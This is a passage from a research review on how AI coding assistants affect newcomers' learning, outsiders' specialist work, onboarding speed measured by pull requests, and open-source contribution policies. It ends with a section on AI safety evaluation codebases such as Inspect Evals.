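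With about ten people per method, none of these differences was statistically significant, so they justify trying the methods but don't prove that they work. The step-by-step method also took about 15 minutes instead of 10. Typing out the AI's code line by line took even longer and did not seem to help much, which fits the Trio result on pasting and typing.

A newcomer could apply the same idea by predicting what a test will do before running it, or by sketching a change before asking an agent for one. It also seems sensible to spend at least a few minutes trying to fix an error before pasting it into the assistant. *AI Cosmos* (2026) offers some support for this. In a randomised trial with 54 people, the largest learning gains came from an assistant that withheld complete solutions and had a workbench where learners could run and debug their own code.

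Teams could also make something like the school tutor. It needed a correct solution to each problem, and for new work nobody has one yet. But a codebase has a long history of accepted changes. A team could have newcomers redo a few of these, with an assistant that knows the original solution and gives only hints. I know of no trial of this, and someone would still have to choose the changes and check the hints. → 

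Reviewing an agent's work carefully may also help. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who accepted changes file by file scored about 78% on comprehension, while those who accepted them automatically scored about 62%. But the students who reviewed file by file had somewhat stronger backgrounds, and they still scored below the average for students who wrote the code themselves.

Testing newcomers without AI is meant to find out whether they have learned the code or only produced changes to it. A mentor could ask a newcomer to explain a recent change, predict what would break if part of it were removed, and fix a small bug without AI. Andrej Karpathy, an Anthropic researcher cited by The Decoder, has argued that students stay motivated to learn when they know they will be tested without AI. That is probably true of some people, but Shen and Tamkin's participants knew about the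 quiz, and those who used AI still did worse.

These checks take up senior engineers' time. In *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*, Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed Adrian Harwood, who runs research software engineering at the University of Manchester. His department never gives junior staff a project to do alone. Senior engineers review the juniors' changes, including AI-written code, and teach them "how to police the tool."

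## Outsiders doing specialist and research work

Harwood's junior engineers have trained as programmers, but an outsider may not know what good work looks like in the new field, which makes it harder to check an assistant's output. Still, outsiders with AI have come surprisingly close to specialists on some tasks, mostly where someone had laid out the steps or the work followed a clear template. They have done worse where the work depended on standards that insiders rarely write down.

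### Consultants doing data science

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues describe a trial at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in March and April 2024. They randomly assigned consultants to use either ChatGPT, running GPT-4, or Google and programming question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow. Both groups had 15 to 20 minutes of training in their tools. Each person then attempted two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes for each, and 487 people finished both. More than 60% had never written code or knew only the basics. As a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

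| Task | Points below data scientists, web only | Points below data scientists, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: clean and combine two data files in Python | 63 | 14 |
| Statistics: find faults in an analysis and interpret a model's output | 32 | 12 |
| Prediction: forecast football results and judge how reliable the forecasts are | 43 | 26 |

On the coding task, the remaining 14-point gap could be due to chance. But people were scored on the share of ten steps they got right, and one wrong step in cleaning data can spoil the final answer. Only five people with ChatGPT got all ten steps right, and nobody without it did.

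The coding task also came with detailed guidelines on how to treat missing, junk and duplicate data, because the researchers wanted to test whether people could write working code, not whether they knew which steps to take. In a real job, a data scientist would usually have to choose those steps. The prediction task left more of the method to the participants, and ChatGPT closed less of the gap there. The scoring may have exaggerated that gap, though. It measured how far a person's forecasts were from the closest set produced by the data scientists, so another data scientist with an equally good but different model would probably have scored below the benchmark too.

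With ChatGPT, consultants who said they were already competent at coding came within 5 points of the data scientists on both coding and statistics. Wiles and colleagues report that the least experienced gained most on these two tasks, but the coding figures fit this poorly, since the competent coders gained 51 points and the average gain was 49. Anyone who doesn't use Python regularly may need much the same help with it.

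These comparisons are between outsiders with AI and specialists without it, so they don't show how the two groups would compare if both had AI. GPT-4 could help with the tasks but would get them wrong on its own. A current agent could probably do much more of the work alone, and an outsider would then contribute mainly by noticing when the agent's answers were wrong.

### What the consultants learned

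After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, on topics such as probability and handling missing data. Those who had used ChatGPT for the tasks did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare the tool to an exoskeleton, which adds strength only while it is worn, and conclude that people retained little or no knowledge once they lost it.

The test supports a weaker conclusion. The researchers asked people about their coding skills beforehand but did not test those skills, so both groups could have learned a little, in roughly equal amounts. The questions were also fairly general, so someone could have learned a lot about cleaning one company's order data without answering them any better. The ChatGPT users did no worse than the others, unlike the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial. They produced far better work in the same time and learned about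 as much, which is a good result for a single task but not for someone who is meant to become a data scientist.

The consultants who used ChatGPT also became worse at judging what it could do. Before and after the tasks, both groups estimated how likely it was to solve various problems. Their estimates were similar at first, but afterwards the ChatGPT users rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did on four problems that GPT-4 could not solve. Their confidence is understandable, since it had just helped them with work they could hardly have begun alone. But outsiders need to know when to stop trusting the assistant and ask a specialist.

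Wiles and colleagues suggest that teams include someone with a deep understanding of data science to check less technical colleagues' work. This seems sensible, but it means that outsiders' work also takes up specialists' time.

### Distance between fields

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) compared outsiders from a nearby field with those from a distant one, whereas BCG's consultants came from broadly similar jobs. In the experiment, 78 employees of IG Group, a British financial technology firm, planned and wrote articles about investing for the firm's website.

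The insiders were web analysts, who regularly wrote such articles. Marketing specialists worked in the same department and knew roughly what the analysts did, but had never written the articles themselves. The technology specialists, the most distant group, were developers and data scientists with no background in marketing or writing, according to a summary from the American Association for Physician Leadership.

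Without AI, the web analysts were significantly better than the other two groups at planning an article, which meant choosing headings and keywords for a topic. Charter reports that with AI, all three groups planned about equally well. AI did not have the same effect on the writing. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* reports that the technology specialists' articles, written with AI, averaged 3.42 on a five-point scale. That was roughly 13% below the averages for the web analysts (3.96) and the marketing specialists (3.92).

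Vendraminelli and colleagues explain the results by "knowledge distance", which is roughly how little an outsider's field has in common with the new one. Planning mostly needs explicit knowledge, such as which headings an article should have, and a language model can supply that to anyone. Good marketing writing also depends on a sense of what will hold a reader's interest. In an article for Fortune (2026), the researchers report that web analysts and marketing specialists shared a vocabulary about engaging customers and targeting an audience. The technology specialists treated the articles more like technical documentation and aimed to be brief and direct, which affected how they edited the AI's drafts.

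On this account, an outsider can make a good draft worse by correcting it to the standards of their own field. A software engineer who moves into machine-learning research might spend a day tidying an experiment script without noticing that it compares two models unfairly. The script would look more professional but still give a misleading result.

The researchers connect their findings to the uneven boundary that *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* described between what AI does well and what it does badly. That boundary can't depend only on the task and seems to depend partly on who is using the AI, because marketing specialists wrote good articles with it while technology specialists wrote worse ones with the same tools.

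The evidence that distance matters is fairly thin. The study had only 78 people across three groups, and the groups differed in more than how close their field was to the analysts'. People who choose technical jobs may like writing less, or have had less practice at it. The gap was also modest, at half a point on a five-point scale, and newer models may have narrowed it by producing drafts that need less editing. A stronger test would include several professions at each distance and also grade the AI's unedited drafts. If those drafts scored higher than the technology specialists' finished articles, that would support the idea that the specialists' editing made the articles worse.

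Software projects also have both explicit and unwritten standards. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues. An outsider who relied only on the tests would have submitted all of those changes.

### Novices in a laboratory

Some specialist work also requires hands-on skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete a series of molecular biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Active Site, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*). In the AI group,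 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within chance (p = 0.76).

These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but it could easily have missed a small benefit.

Evidence on experienced scientists is harder to find. A 2024 paper on AI in materials discovery was widely discussed, but MIT disowned it in 2025, so its findings can't be used as evidence.

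### A fixed task in machine-learning research

Machine-learning research needs no laboratory skills, and many of its results are numbers that are easy to check. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on new data. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time.

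METR found that people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours. People with the newer model were therefore about 1.8 times as fast (8/4.4).

The 1.8-fold speedup compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown in METR's first trial, which compared AI with no AI. The pilot is consistent with different total gains from Fable 5, depending on how long people would have taken to reach the same level without AI. If they would have taken 16 hours, Fable 5 made them about 3.6 times as fast. If they would have taken only 8 hours, Fable 5 made them 1.8 times as fast and Opus 4.6 made no difference.

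However, comparing two models on one task avoids the main problems with Becker and colleagues' rerun, because participants never have to work without AI and can't withhold tasks.

A fixed task leaves out choosing what to work on, which is a large part of research and likely to be difficult for outsiders. Speeding up a script also gives quick feedback because anyone can see whether it runs faster, although checking that it still trains the model properly takes more knowledge. If the explanation based on distance is right, outsiders should do relatively well on a task like this and worse when they have to decide which experiment to run. Researchers could test this with the same design by recruiting people with and without machine-learning experience and giving them both kinds of task.

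### Three measures of uplift

Beyond such trials, AI also changes which tasks people, especially outsiders, take on. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three kinds of uplift, meaning the change in a person's speed or output caused by access to AI.

Let x⁰ be the amount of each task a person did before AI and x¹ the amount they do with it. Let t⁰ and t¹ be the hours each task takes without AI and with it, and let u be the value of a set of completed tasks. Then, adding up over all tasks,

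uplift on old tasks = Σt⁰x⁰ / Σt¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σt⁰x¹ / Σt¹x¹

uplift in value = u(x¹) / u(x⁰)

Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster someone could do their former work with AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their current work would take without it. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth with AI.

In one METR example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests. A document always takes one hour. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of the day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer does best by spending half the day on each. That produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request without AI, and 4 of each with it.

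| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.67 |
| Value | 4 / 1.79 | 2.24 |
| New tasks | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3.00 |

The three measures are in this order because the engineer chooses the best mix of work. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and done 1.67 times as much of it. The new mix must be worth at least as much as that, so value rises by a factor of at least 1.67. Without AI, the engineer could have done the new mix at a third of its current volume. The old mix must have been worth at least as much as that, so value rises by a factor of at most 3. The argument assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

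It also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly, which outsiders may not do. The BCG consultants overrated ChatGPT after using it, and someone who makes that mistake could drop useful work for work that AI does badly. Newcomers also have good reason to choose some tasks for what they will learn, even if the work is worth little today. METR accepts that such complications can reverse the order of the measures.

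In METR's survey of technical workers, the median gain was larger in speed than in value, as expected. People who say how much faster AI makes them are probably thinking of their present work, so their answers are closest to uplift on new tasks, which is normally the largest of the three kinds of uplift.

### Tasks nobody would have done by hand

Gains in speed exceed gains in value most for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that when people take on such tasks, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor. One of the two built almost no personal apps until a model could produce a working one at the first attempt, which suggests that the apps were not worth much effort, even though each would once have taken months and now takes minutes.

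Someone who could write an app in a weekend and never does probably doesn't value it highly. That inference is weaker for outsiders. A biologist who would first have to spend a year learning to program might leave an analysis undone even if it were worth several months' work.

In a team, somebody else could often have done the work. In an invented example, a biologist would need 200 hours to build a data-processing program without AI, including the time to learn how, and needs 4 hours with an agent, so the uplift on that task is 50. But a colleague who programs could have built it in 6 hours, and now spends 1 hour checking the biologist's version. The team spends 5 hours instead of 6, so it saves one hour. If the colleague was too busy to build it, the team has gained a program it would not otherwise have had, and the program's value depends on what the analysis is for.

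### Developers working beyond their own skills

A survey of Microsoft developers in August 2026 provides some evidence on how often such work happens. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 331 developers to the question of whether there was anything they could now do at work because of AI that they couldn't do before.

| What developers described | Share of answers |
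|---|---|
| Familiar work, done faster | 45.0% |
| Work beyond their skill, knowledge or capacity | 24.2% |
| Work they could have done but had never started | 12.7% |
| New work created by AI, such as directing agents | 12.4% |
| No specific task | 5.7% |

When asked to name something new, the largest group described doing the same things faster. About a quarter said they had gone beyond their own abilities or capacity. One developer who had depended on others for SQL, a database query language, could now do data analysis and reporting. Another had worked only on the back end, the part of a system users don't see, and could now work on the whole system.

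Most of these developers were moving into work close to their own field. A back-end programmer who starts building web pages already knows how to test code and read an error message, and is more like IG's marketing specialists than its technology specialists. The survey therefore offers little evidence about people who come to software from biology or law. The 24.2% also includes people who mainly lacked time or staff, and some whom AI helped to write clearer English.

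Many of the 12.7% who described work they had never got round to were probably describing Cadillac tasks. One developer used AI to automate some tedious web portal updates in an hour, and said this saved 80 hours of manual work. But the developer would never have done the updates by hand, and thought the 30 hours needed to automate them without AI would have been too hard to justify. The updates were therefore presumably worth less than 30 hours of the developer's other work, even though the reported saving was 80 hours.

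Some answers were about joining new projects. One developer claimed they could start working on a new codebase within 30 minutes, when getting acquainted with one used to take several days. Another said they could now "learn and troubleshoot without bothering my boss or my peers." If such experiences are common, AI is reducing the time newcomers need to get started and the demands they place on experienced colleagues. But people have often misjudged how much AI speeds them up, and a developer who starts working on a codebase after half an hour may not yet understand it.

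Only 8.9% of the 4,000 developers Microsoft invited replied, and 89% of those in the analysis said AI helped them "quite a bit" or "a lot", so enthusiasts may well be overrepresented. Language models did most of the sorting of answers into categories, but their choices closely matched those of a researcher who independently sorted 50 of the answers.

Choudhuri and colleagues worry that some developers will become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge. The danger is greater for outsiders, who may never have been able to judge it. The researchers argue that people who use AI to work beyond their skills can acquire those skills if they stay engaged with the work, but will otherwise need the same help next time. That fits the experiments in which people who asked AI for explanations learned more than those who asked for answers. But the survey covered a single point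 in time, so it can't show how many developers who had worked beyond their skills later acquired them.

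## Company and open-source records of how fast newcomers contribute

If developers can start work on a new codebase within half an hour, as one at Microsoft said, new hires should be getting their changes accepted sooner than they used to. The only large body of data on this comes from DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity. It shows that new hires who use AI every day finish their first ten pull requests in about half the time. A higher rate of pull requests could explain most or all of that gap, even if nobody learned the code any faster.

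### DX's figures for new hires

DX's *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* (2025) covers six multinational companies and groups new hires by how often they used AI.

| Use of AI | Days to tenth pull request |
|---|---|
| Daily | 49 |
| Weekly | 73.5 |
| Monthly | 84 |
| None | 91 |

After three months, half of the new hires without AI had not reached ten pull requests, compared with fewer than 20% of those who used AI daily. DX concludes that AI helps new hires understand codebases, internal processes and good practice faster, but it measured only pull requests.

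DX doesn't say how many new hires it studied, or whether it compared people within the same company. Companies differ in how large they expect pull requests to be. If the companies with the most daily AI users also prefer small, frequent ones, their new hires would reach ten pull requests sooner even if AI made no difference.

To support its choice of measure, DX quotes Brian Houck, a Microsoft researcher, who says that by a developer's tenth pull request he has a better than even chance of predicting their pattern of output two years later. Even if he is right, using AI to reach the tenth pull request sooner may not change later output. Developers who start quickly may stay quick because of their ability or the kind of job they have, and AI would not change either of those by bringing the tenth pull request forward.

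### More pull requests without faster learning

Chen and Stratton estimate that AI agents raised pull requests by 23% in the companies that adopted them. Suppose AI raises a new hire's rate of pull requests by the same share from the first day and has no effect on learning. A new hire who would have needed 91 days without AI would then need 91/1.23, or about 74 days. The higher rate would therefore account for 17 days of the 42-day difference between daily users and non-users.

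That correction is probably too small. The 23% is an average across whole companies, including engineers who rarely used the agents, while DX's 49-day figure describes daily AI users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed individual developers on GitHub and estimated that interactive agents raised their pull requests by 65%. DX reports that after onboarding, daily users merged 1.3 pull requests a week, twice the 0.65 merged by non-users.

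| Rise in the rate of pull requests | Where the figure comes from | Days to tenth | Days of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Chen and Stratton, companies adopting agents | 74 | 17 |
| 65% | Demirer and colleagues, individuals adopting interactive agents | 55 | 36 |
| 86% | The rise needed to explain the whole gap | 49 | 42 |
| 100% | DX, daily users against non-users after onboarding | 45.5 | All 42 |

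If AI only doubled the rate at which newcomers submit pull requests, they would reach their tenth slightly earlier than DX observed. If they submit nothing during a two-week set-up period that AI does not shorten, doubling the rate afterwards puts the tenth pull request at 14 + 77/2 = 52.5 days. That is only 3.5 days later than DX observed, and faster learning would need to explain only that difference.

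Daily users might merge more after onboarding partly because AI helped them learn the code better during it. DX's data don't show whether that happened or whether the tool multiplied their output without teaching them anything, as in the earlier learning-curve example.

DX's numbers also imply, oddly, that newcomers produced pull requests faster while they were still learning than after onboarding. Ten pull requests in 91 days is 0.77 a week, and ten in 49 days is 1.43, but the rates DX gives for the period after onboarding are 0.65 and 1.3. Perhaps the newcomers' first tasks were small, or DX calculated the two sets of figures from different people or with different kinds of average. If first tasks are small, many newcomers could reach their tenth pull request well before they know the codebase.

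### Who uses AI every day

DX did not assign AI at random, so daily users may differ from other new hires. They may be more enthusiastic or more confident programmers.

People can use a coding assistant daily only if they code daily. A new hire who waits a month for permissions, or whose job involves a lot of meetings, will use it less and will also merge fewer changes. Frequency of use therefore partly reflects how much coding someone's job involves. This could explain the steady improvement from monthly to weekly to daily users even if AI did not cause it.

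Other data show little sign that AI users reach ten sooner by making smaller changes. Chen and Stratton found that agents raised lines of code by 30%, slightly more than they raised the number of pull requests, so the average change probably did not shrink. Robbes, Matricon and Degueule (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects and found that commits made with an agent were larger than those made by people alone. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) covers 33,228 merged pull requests in vLLM and SGLang, two projects for running language models. The size of these pull requests stayed stable while their number rose.

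None of these studies analyzed new hires separately, and their first tasks may be unusually small with or without AI. Larger changes are not necessarily better, since a model may write fifty lines where an experienced developer would write ten.

### The 2026 update

DX has since repeated the analysis with a much larger sample. *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (Reock, 2026) reports that the average time to tenth pull request was 33 days in April 2026, down from 39 in the last quarter of 2025. Reock, DX's deputy chief technology officer, used a random sample of 400 companies and data from October 2025 to February 2026. The figures cover only daily AI users.

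The fall from 39 to 33 days can't be attributed to AI with any confidence because there is no group of non-users for comparison. An 18% rise in the rate of pull requests would produce that fall. Reock also puts the total reduction since early 2024 at more than 50%, but companies' hiring and how they divide up work may have changed over those two years.

Reock notes that many companies now direct their developers to use AI, so the daily users of 2026 presumably include more reluctant people than those of 2025. If DX's results merely reflected keen users, the average should have risen as reluctant users joined. It fell, which counts somewhat against that explanation, although better agents could have raised everyone's rate of pull requests at the same time.

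The short data period could also have made the times look shorter than they were. Someone who started in January 2026 and needed 91 days could not have reached ten pull requests by the end of February. If DX grouped people by start date and averaged only those who had reached ten, it left out the slowest of the recent hires. Reock does not explain how the analysis dealt with this, but acknowledges that time to tenth pull request does not measure quality, rework or how well new hires understand their systems.

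### Newcomers and veterans with the same tools

DX's *Does tenure change how developers benefit from AI tools?* (2025) covers 16,301 developers at companies with at least 500 engineers. Among developers who did not use AI, those hired before 2024 merged more pull requests a week than more recent hires. Recent hires who used AI daily merged more than longer-serving developers who did not use it. Comparing newcomers with longer-serving developers who also use AI would get closer to measuring learning.

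DX treats this as a sign that newcomers are catching up, but in that comparison only the newcomers had the tool. Daily users had the highest output regardless of tenure, and DX also concludes that people with deep product knowledge benefit most from AI. If so, AI may be widening the gap between newcomers and veterans when both use it.

DX could test this by dividing recent hires' output by longer-serving colleagues' output, separately for daily users and non-users. Even then, "recent" would be a poor measure of "new", because the data are from August 2025, when someone hired in January 2024 would have been in the job for about 19 months.

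DX also found that recent hires who used AI only occasionally merged fewer changes than their longer-serving peers, and suggested that occasional use might slow them down. But recent hires who didn't use AI also merged fewer changes than their peers, so the gap may only reflect tenure. In a separate DX sample of more than 20,000 developers, new hires who used AI daily merged up to 55% more changes than experienced colleagues who used it less often.

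### Code written and work finished

Ten merged pull requests may also represent less finished work than they used to. Chen and Stratton's data covered about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026 and came from Jellyfish, another company that sells engineering analytics. Their method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths, which seems reasonable if, as they argue, adoption timing depended largely on how long legal and security approval took.

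| Measure | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three increases from agents were statistically significant. For assistants, only the increase in commits was.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks and whole projects that teams marked as complete in Jira, a program for tracking work. Neither count rose significantly after companies adopted agents, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. The researchers also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take and found no change in the average, which suggests that larger tasks were not hiding a real gain.

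If pull requests rose by 23% and finished tasks by at most 12%, ten pull requests now represent no more finished work than about nine did before (10 × 1.12/1.23). This estimate is rough because it ignores the uncertainty in the 23%. It is also an average across whole companies, and the figure for new hires could be higher or lower.

Demirer and colleagues found an even larger gap between the increases in code and in finished software among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Interactive agents raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases (the packaged versions that users install) by only 20%.

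The researchers explain this by the human work that remains after someone has written the code, such as reviewing, merging and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that work, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong the effect is. Let X be the amount of code and H the human work that follows, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration). Finished output is then

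Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If AI doubles X while H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y by only 26%.

For a new hire, much of H is the time colleagues spend reviewing changes and explaining what is wrong. So an agent that doubles the amount of code a newcomer writes, without reducing the need for review, would add much less to what the team finishes. Onboarding also depends heavily on technical and institutional knowledge. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer told Eastwood that AI can relieve bottlenecks so long as the process doesn't depend on either kind of knowledge.

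It is also unclear who gains most. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among developers who had been less active, but these could include veterans with other duties as well as newcomers. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to spot AI-written Python functions in the work of 170,000 developers, and found that experienced programmers got nearly all the gains. Neither study measured how long people had worked on a particular codebase.

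### Asking the AI before asking a colleague

Company logs of pull requests also leave out the time veterans spend answering questions. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed records of how staff used its coding agent, Claude Code. Of those surveyed, 42% used Claude every day to understand existing code. Many people had started to ask Claude first about things they would once have asked a colleague.

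One employee said 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. Another said Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, but that the remaining 20% was crucial. A senior engineer found it sad that junior staff asked fewer questions, but added that "they definitely get their questions answered more effectively and learn faster."

That is encouraging, but it is one senior person's impression of junior colleagues, and the study did not test what they had learned. Other engineers worried about losing what they used to pick up by accident. Someone tracking down a hard bug reads a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant and learns how the system works along the way, whereas Claude often goes straight to the problem.

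Mentors also benefit from newcomers' questions, because they learn what a newcomer has misunderstood. If the newcomer asks Claude instead, the mentor may not discover the misunderstanding until it appears in a pull request. However, about half of those interviewed reported no change in how they worked with their team, so newcomers who ask fewer questions do not always have less contact with their colleagues.

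Claude probably can't answer some of the questions that still go to colleagues. One engineer called this the "cold start problem" because they knew a lot about how their team's code worked that Claude would not know by default, and they often found it quicker to do a task themselves than to explain it all. Newcomers can't explain it to Claude because they don't know it yet.

AI could save senior developers considerable time on questions. If it took over 80% of the 10 to 20 hours that Beko's senior developers reported spending on each new hire, it would save them 8 to 16 hours. If the new hire also merged an extra 0.65 pull requests a week, the difference in DX's data, and each took half an hour to review, the extra reviewing would take about 20 minutes a week and offset the time saved after roughly 25 to 50 weeks. But Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after companies adopted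 agents, and even a few extra minutes on every review would offset the time saved sooner.

Anthropic's staff build the tool, had early access to it, and were more familiar with language models than most new hires would be. Their answers were also not anonymous. The company acknowledges most of this and says its findings probably don't generalise to other organisations.

### First contributions to open-source projects

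Open-source maintainers, unlike a company's staff, are not obliged to review the work of newcomers, whom they usually haven't chosen. First-time contributors to open-source projects have been doing worse. Many projects label tasks suitable for beginners "good first issue". *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,117 attempts at such tasks by people making their first pull request to a project. The data came from 37 popular projects, 30 of which used the label.

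Projects merged 61.9% of these pull requests in the year to June 2023 and 42.2% in the year to June 2025. Changes in the mix of bug fixes, features, documentation and other tasks would have lowered the overall rate by only about three percentage points if each kind of task had kept its earlier merge rate. The share of issues that projects labelled for beginners also fell, from 0.91% before January 2024 to 0.63% afterwards.

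The timing fits the spread of AI, but Hoshikawa and colleagues call the evidence for a link anecdotal. One project, yt-dlp, labelled far fewer beginner tasks after introducing spam protection. Others cut back without giving a reason, and most showed no clear trend. Newcomers' descriptions of their changes also became 57% longer over the four years, with a jump around January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. Changes with longer descriptions were not more likely to be accepted.

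Other records give a more positive picture of participation. The number of contributors to vLLM and SGLang rose along with the number of pull requests. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted AI. It found slightly broader participation after adoption, though not consistently across groups of projects, and issues took longer to resolve. Broader participation does not show that each contributor becomes useful sooner.

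### Why projects limit newcomers

The main difficulty is that, with AI, pull requests take much less effort to write than to review. GitHub observes in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that a person still takes about as long as ever to review one. Mitchell (2026), in *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers*, reports that the number of pull requests merged on GitHub nearly doubled in a year. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that Vercel's AI SDK project had a backlog of almost 800 pull requests and more than 1,000 open issues by late June.

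Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, argue that AI has also made a newcomer's first contribution weaker evidence that the person is worth teaching. Writing a plausible change used to take effort, so even a poor first attempt suggested to maintainers that reviewing it might help train a future colleague.

An invented example shows why reviewing newcomers' changes may no longer be worth maintainers' time. Suppose reviewing a stranger's first change takes a maintainer two hours longer than making the change alone. If one newcomer in ten goes on to save the project 40 hours, each review saves four hours on average and is worthwhile. If a surge in AI-written submissions reduces that to one in 40, the average saving falls to one hour. Newcomers who intend to stay are as valuable as before, but finding them takes maintainers more time.

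The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) says that reviewing contributions to the Godot game engine is tedious and is rewarding mainly because it helps train future maintainers, a reward that disappears when the feedback goes to a machine. Since June, anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests has needed permission to add a feature or reorganise much of the code. Godot also announced a ban on using AI to write substantial pieces of code.

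Outright bans on AI in code contributions are still uncommon. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245 of them. They added policies from 36 other well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. But about two-thirds required a high level of human involvement, and some restricted new contributors in particular. The Python tool mypy, for example, closes newcomers' pull requests if a model wrote most of the code with little human input.

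Robles and German found that only 17 of 209 projects explicitly treated new and regular contributors differently. Six reserved beginner tasks for people who wanted to learn, and LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, bans AI from those tasks. Projects that ban AI-written code may still let newcomers use AI to study the project. OpenJDK, which develops the Java language, lets contributors use AI privately to understand and debug its code, so long as they don't submit what it generates.

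Other limits apply whether or not a contributor uses AI. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes how GitHub began letting maintainers accept pull requests only from collaborators, people who already have permission to change the code. In June, GitHub (2026) also let maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. With a cap of two and a two-week wait for each review, a newcomer would need at least ten weeks to merge ten changes, however quickly an agent wrote them. Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and since October they have been able to automate this based on an account's age or number of merged pull requests.

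Good automatic checks can make such limits less necessary. The networking tool curl stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after the share of genuine reports fell from more than 15% to less than 5%. Its maintainer blamed low-quality AI reports. But according to Chiang, curl still accepts outside pull requests without difficulty, because nobody has to look at one until it has passed about 200 automated jobs. If some of those jobs fail, a newcomer with an agent can work through the failures without taking up anyone else's time.

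MacManus reports that the maintainers of the drawing tool tldraw and the agent framework Flue go further by refusing all pull requests from outsiders, and that they prefer to have their own agents write the changes. Chiang wants projects to give more credit for other kinds of help, such as reviewing changes, describing problems clearly and writing tests that reproduce them. A newcomer could become very useful through this work without ever reaching a tenth merged pull request.

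## How far the evidence applies to AI safety codebases

Some AI safety projects already prefer that outsiders report problems rather than submit code. Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for language models, now takes pull requests only from people its maintainers have approved in advance, according to the project's package page, Generality Labs' *inspect-evals*. Anyone else who finds a faulty test can describe the problem and upload logs that demonstrate it. To do this well, a person has to tell a faulty test from a fair one that the model failed, and very few studies of AI assistants have measured anything like that skill. The evidence on onboarding therefore applies much better to some kinds of work on AI safety research code than to others.

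### What an outsider would have to learn

Inspect Evals runs on Inspect, an open-source framework developed by the UK government's AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset of questions or tasks, a model or agent that attempts them, any tools the agent may use, and a scorer that checks whether each attempt succeeded. Many evaluations also need a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run commands without harming anything outside it.

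A Python programmer could probably learn to run and modify a simple evaluation within days. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations to imitate, and the institute publishes an index of the documentation for coding agents. Installing Inspect Evals takes only a few commands. Learning how an evaluation can be misleading takes longer. For example, an agent may fail because the sandbox lacks a program it needs.

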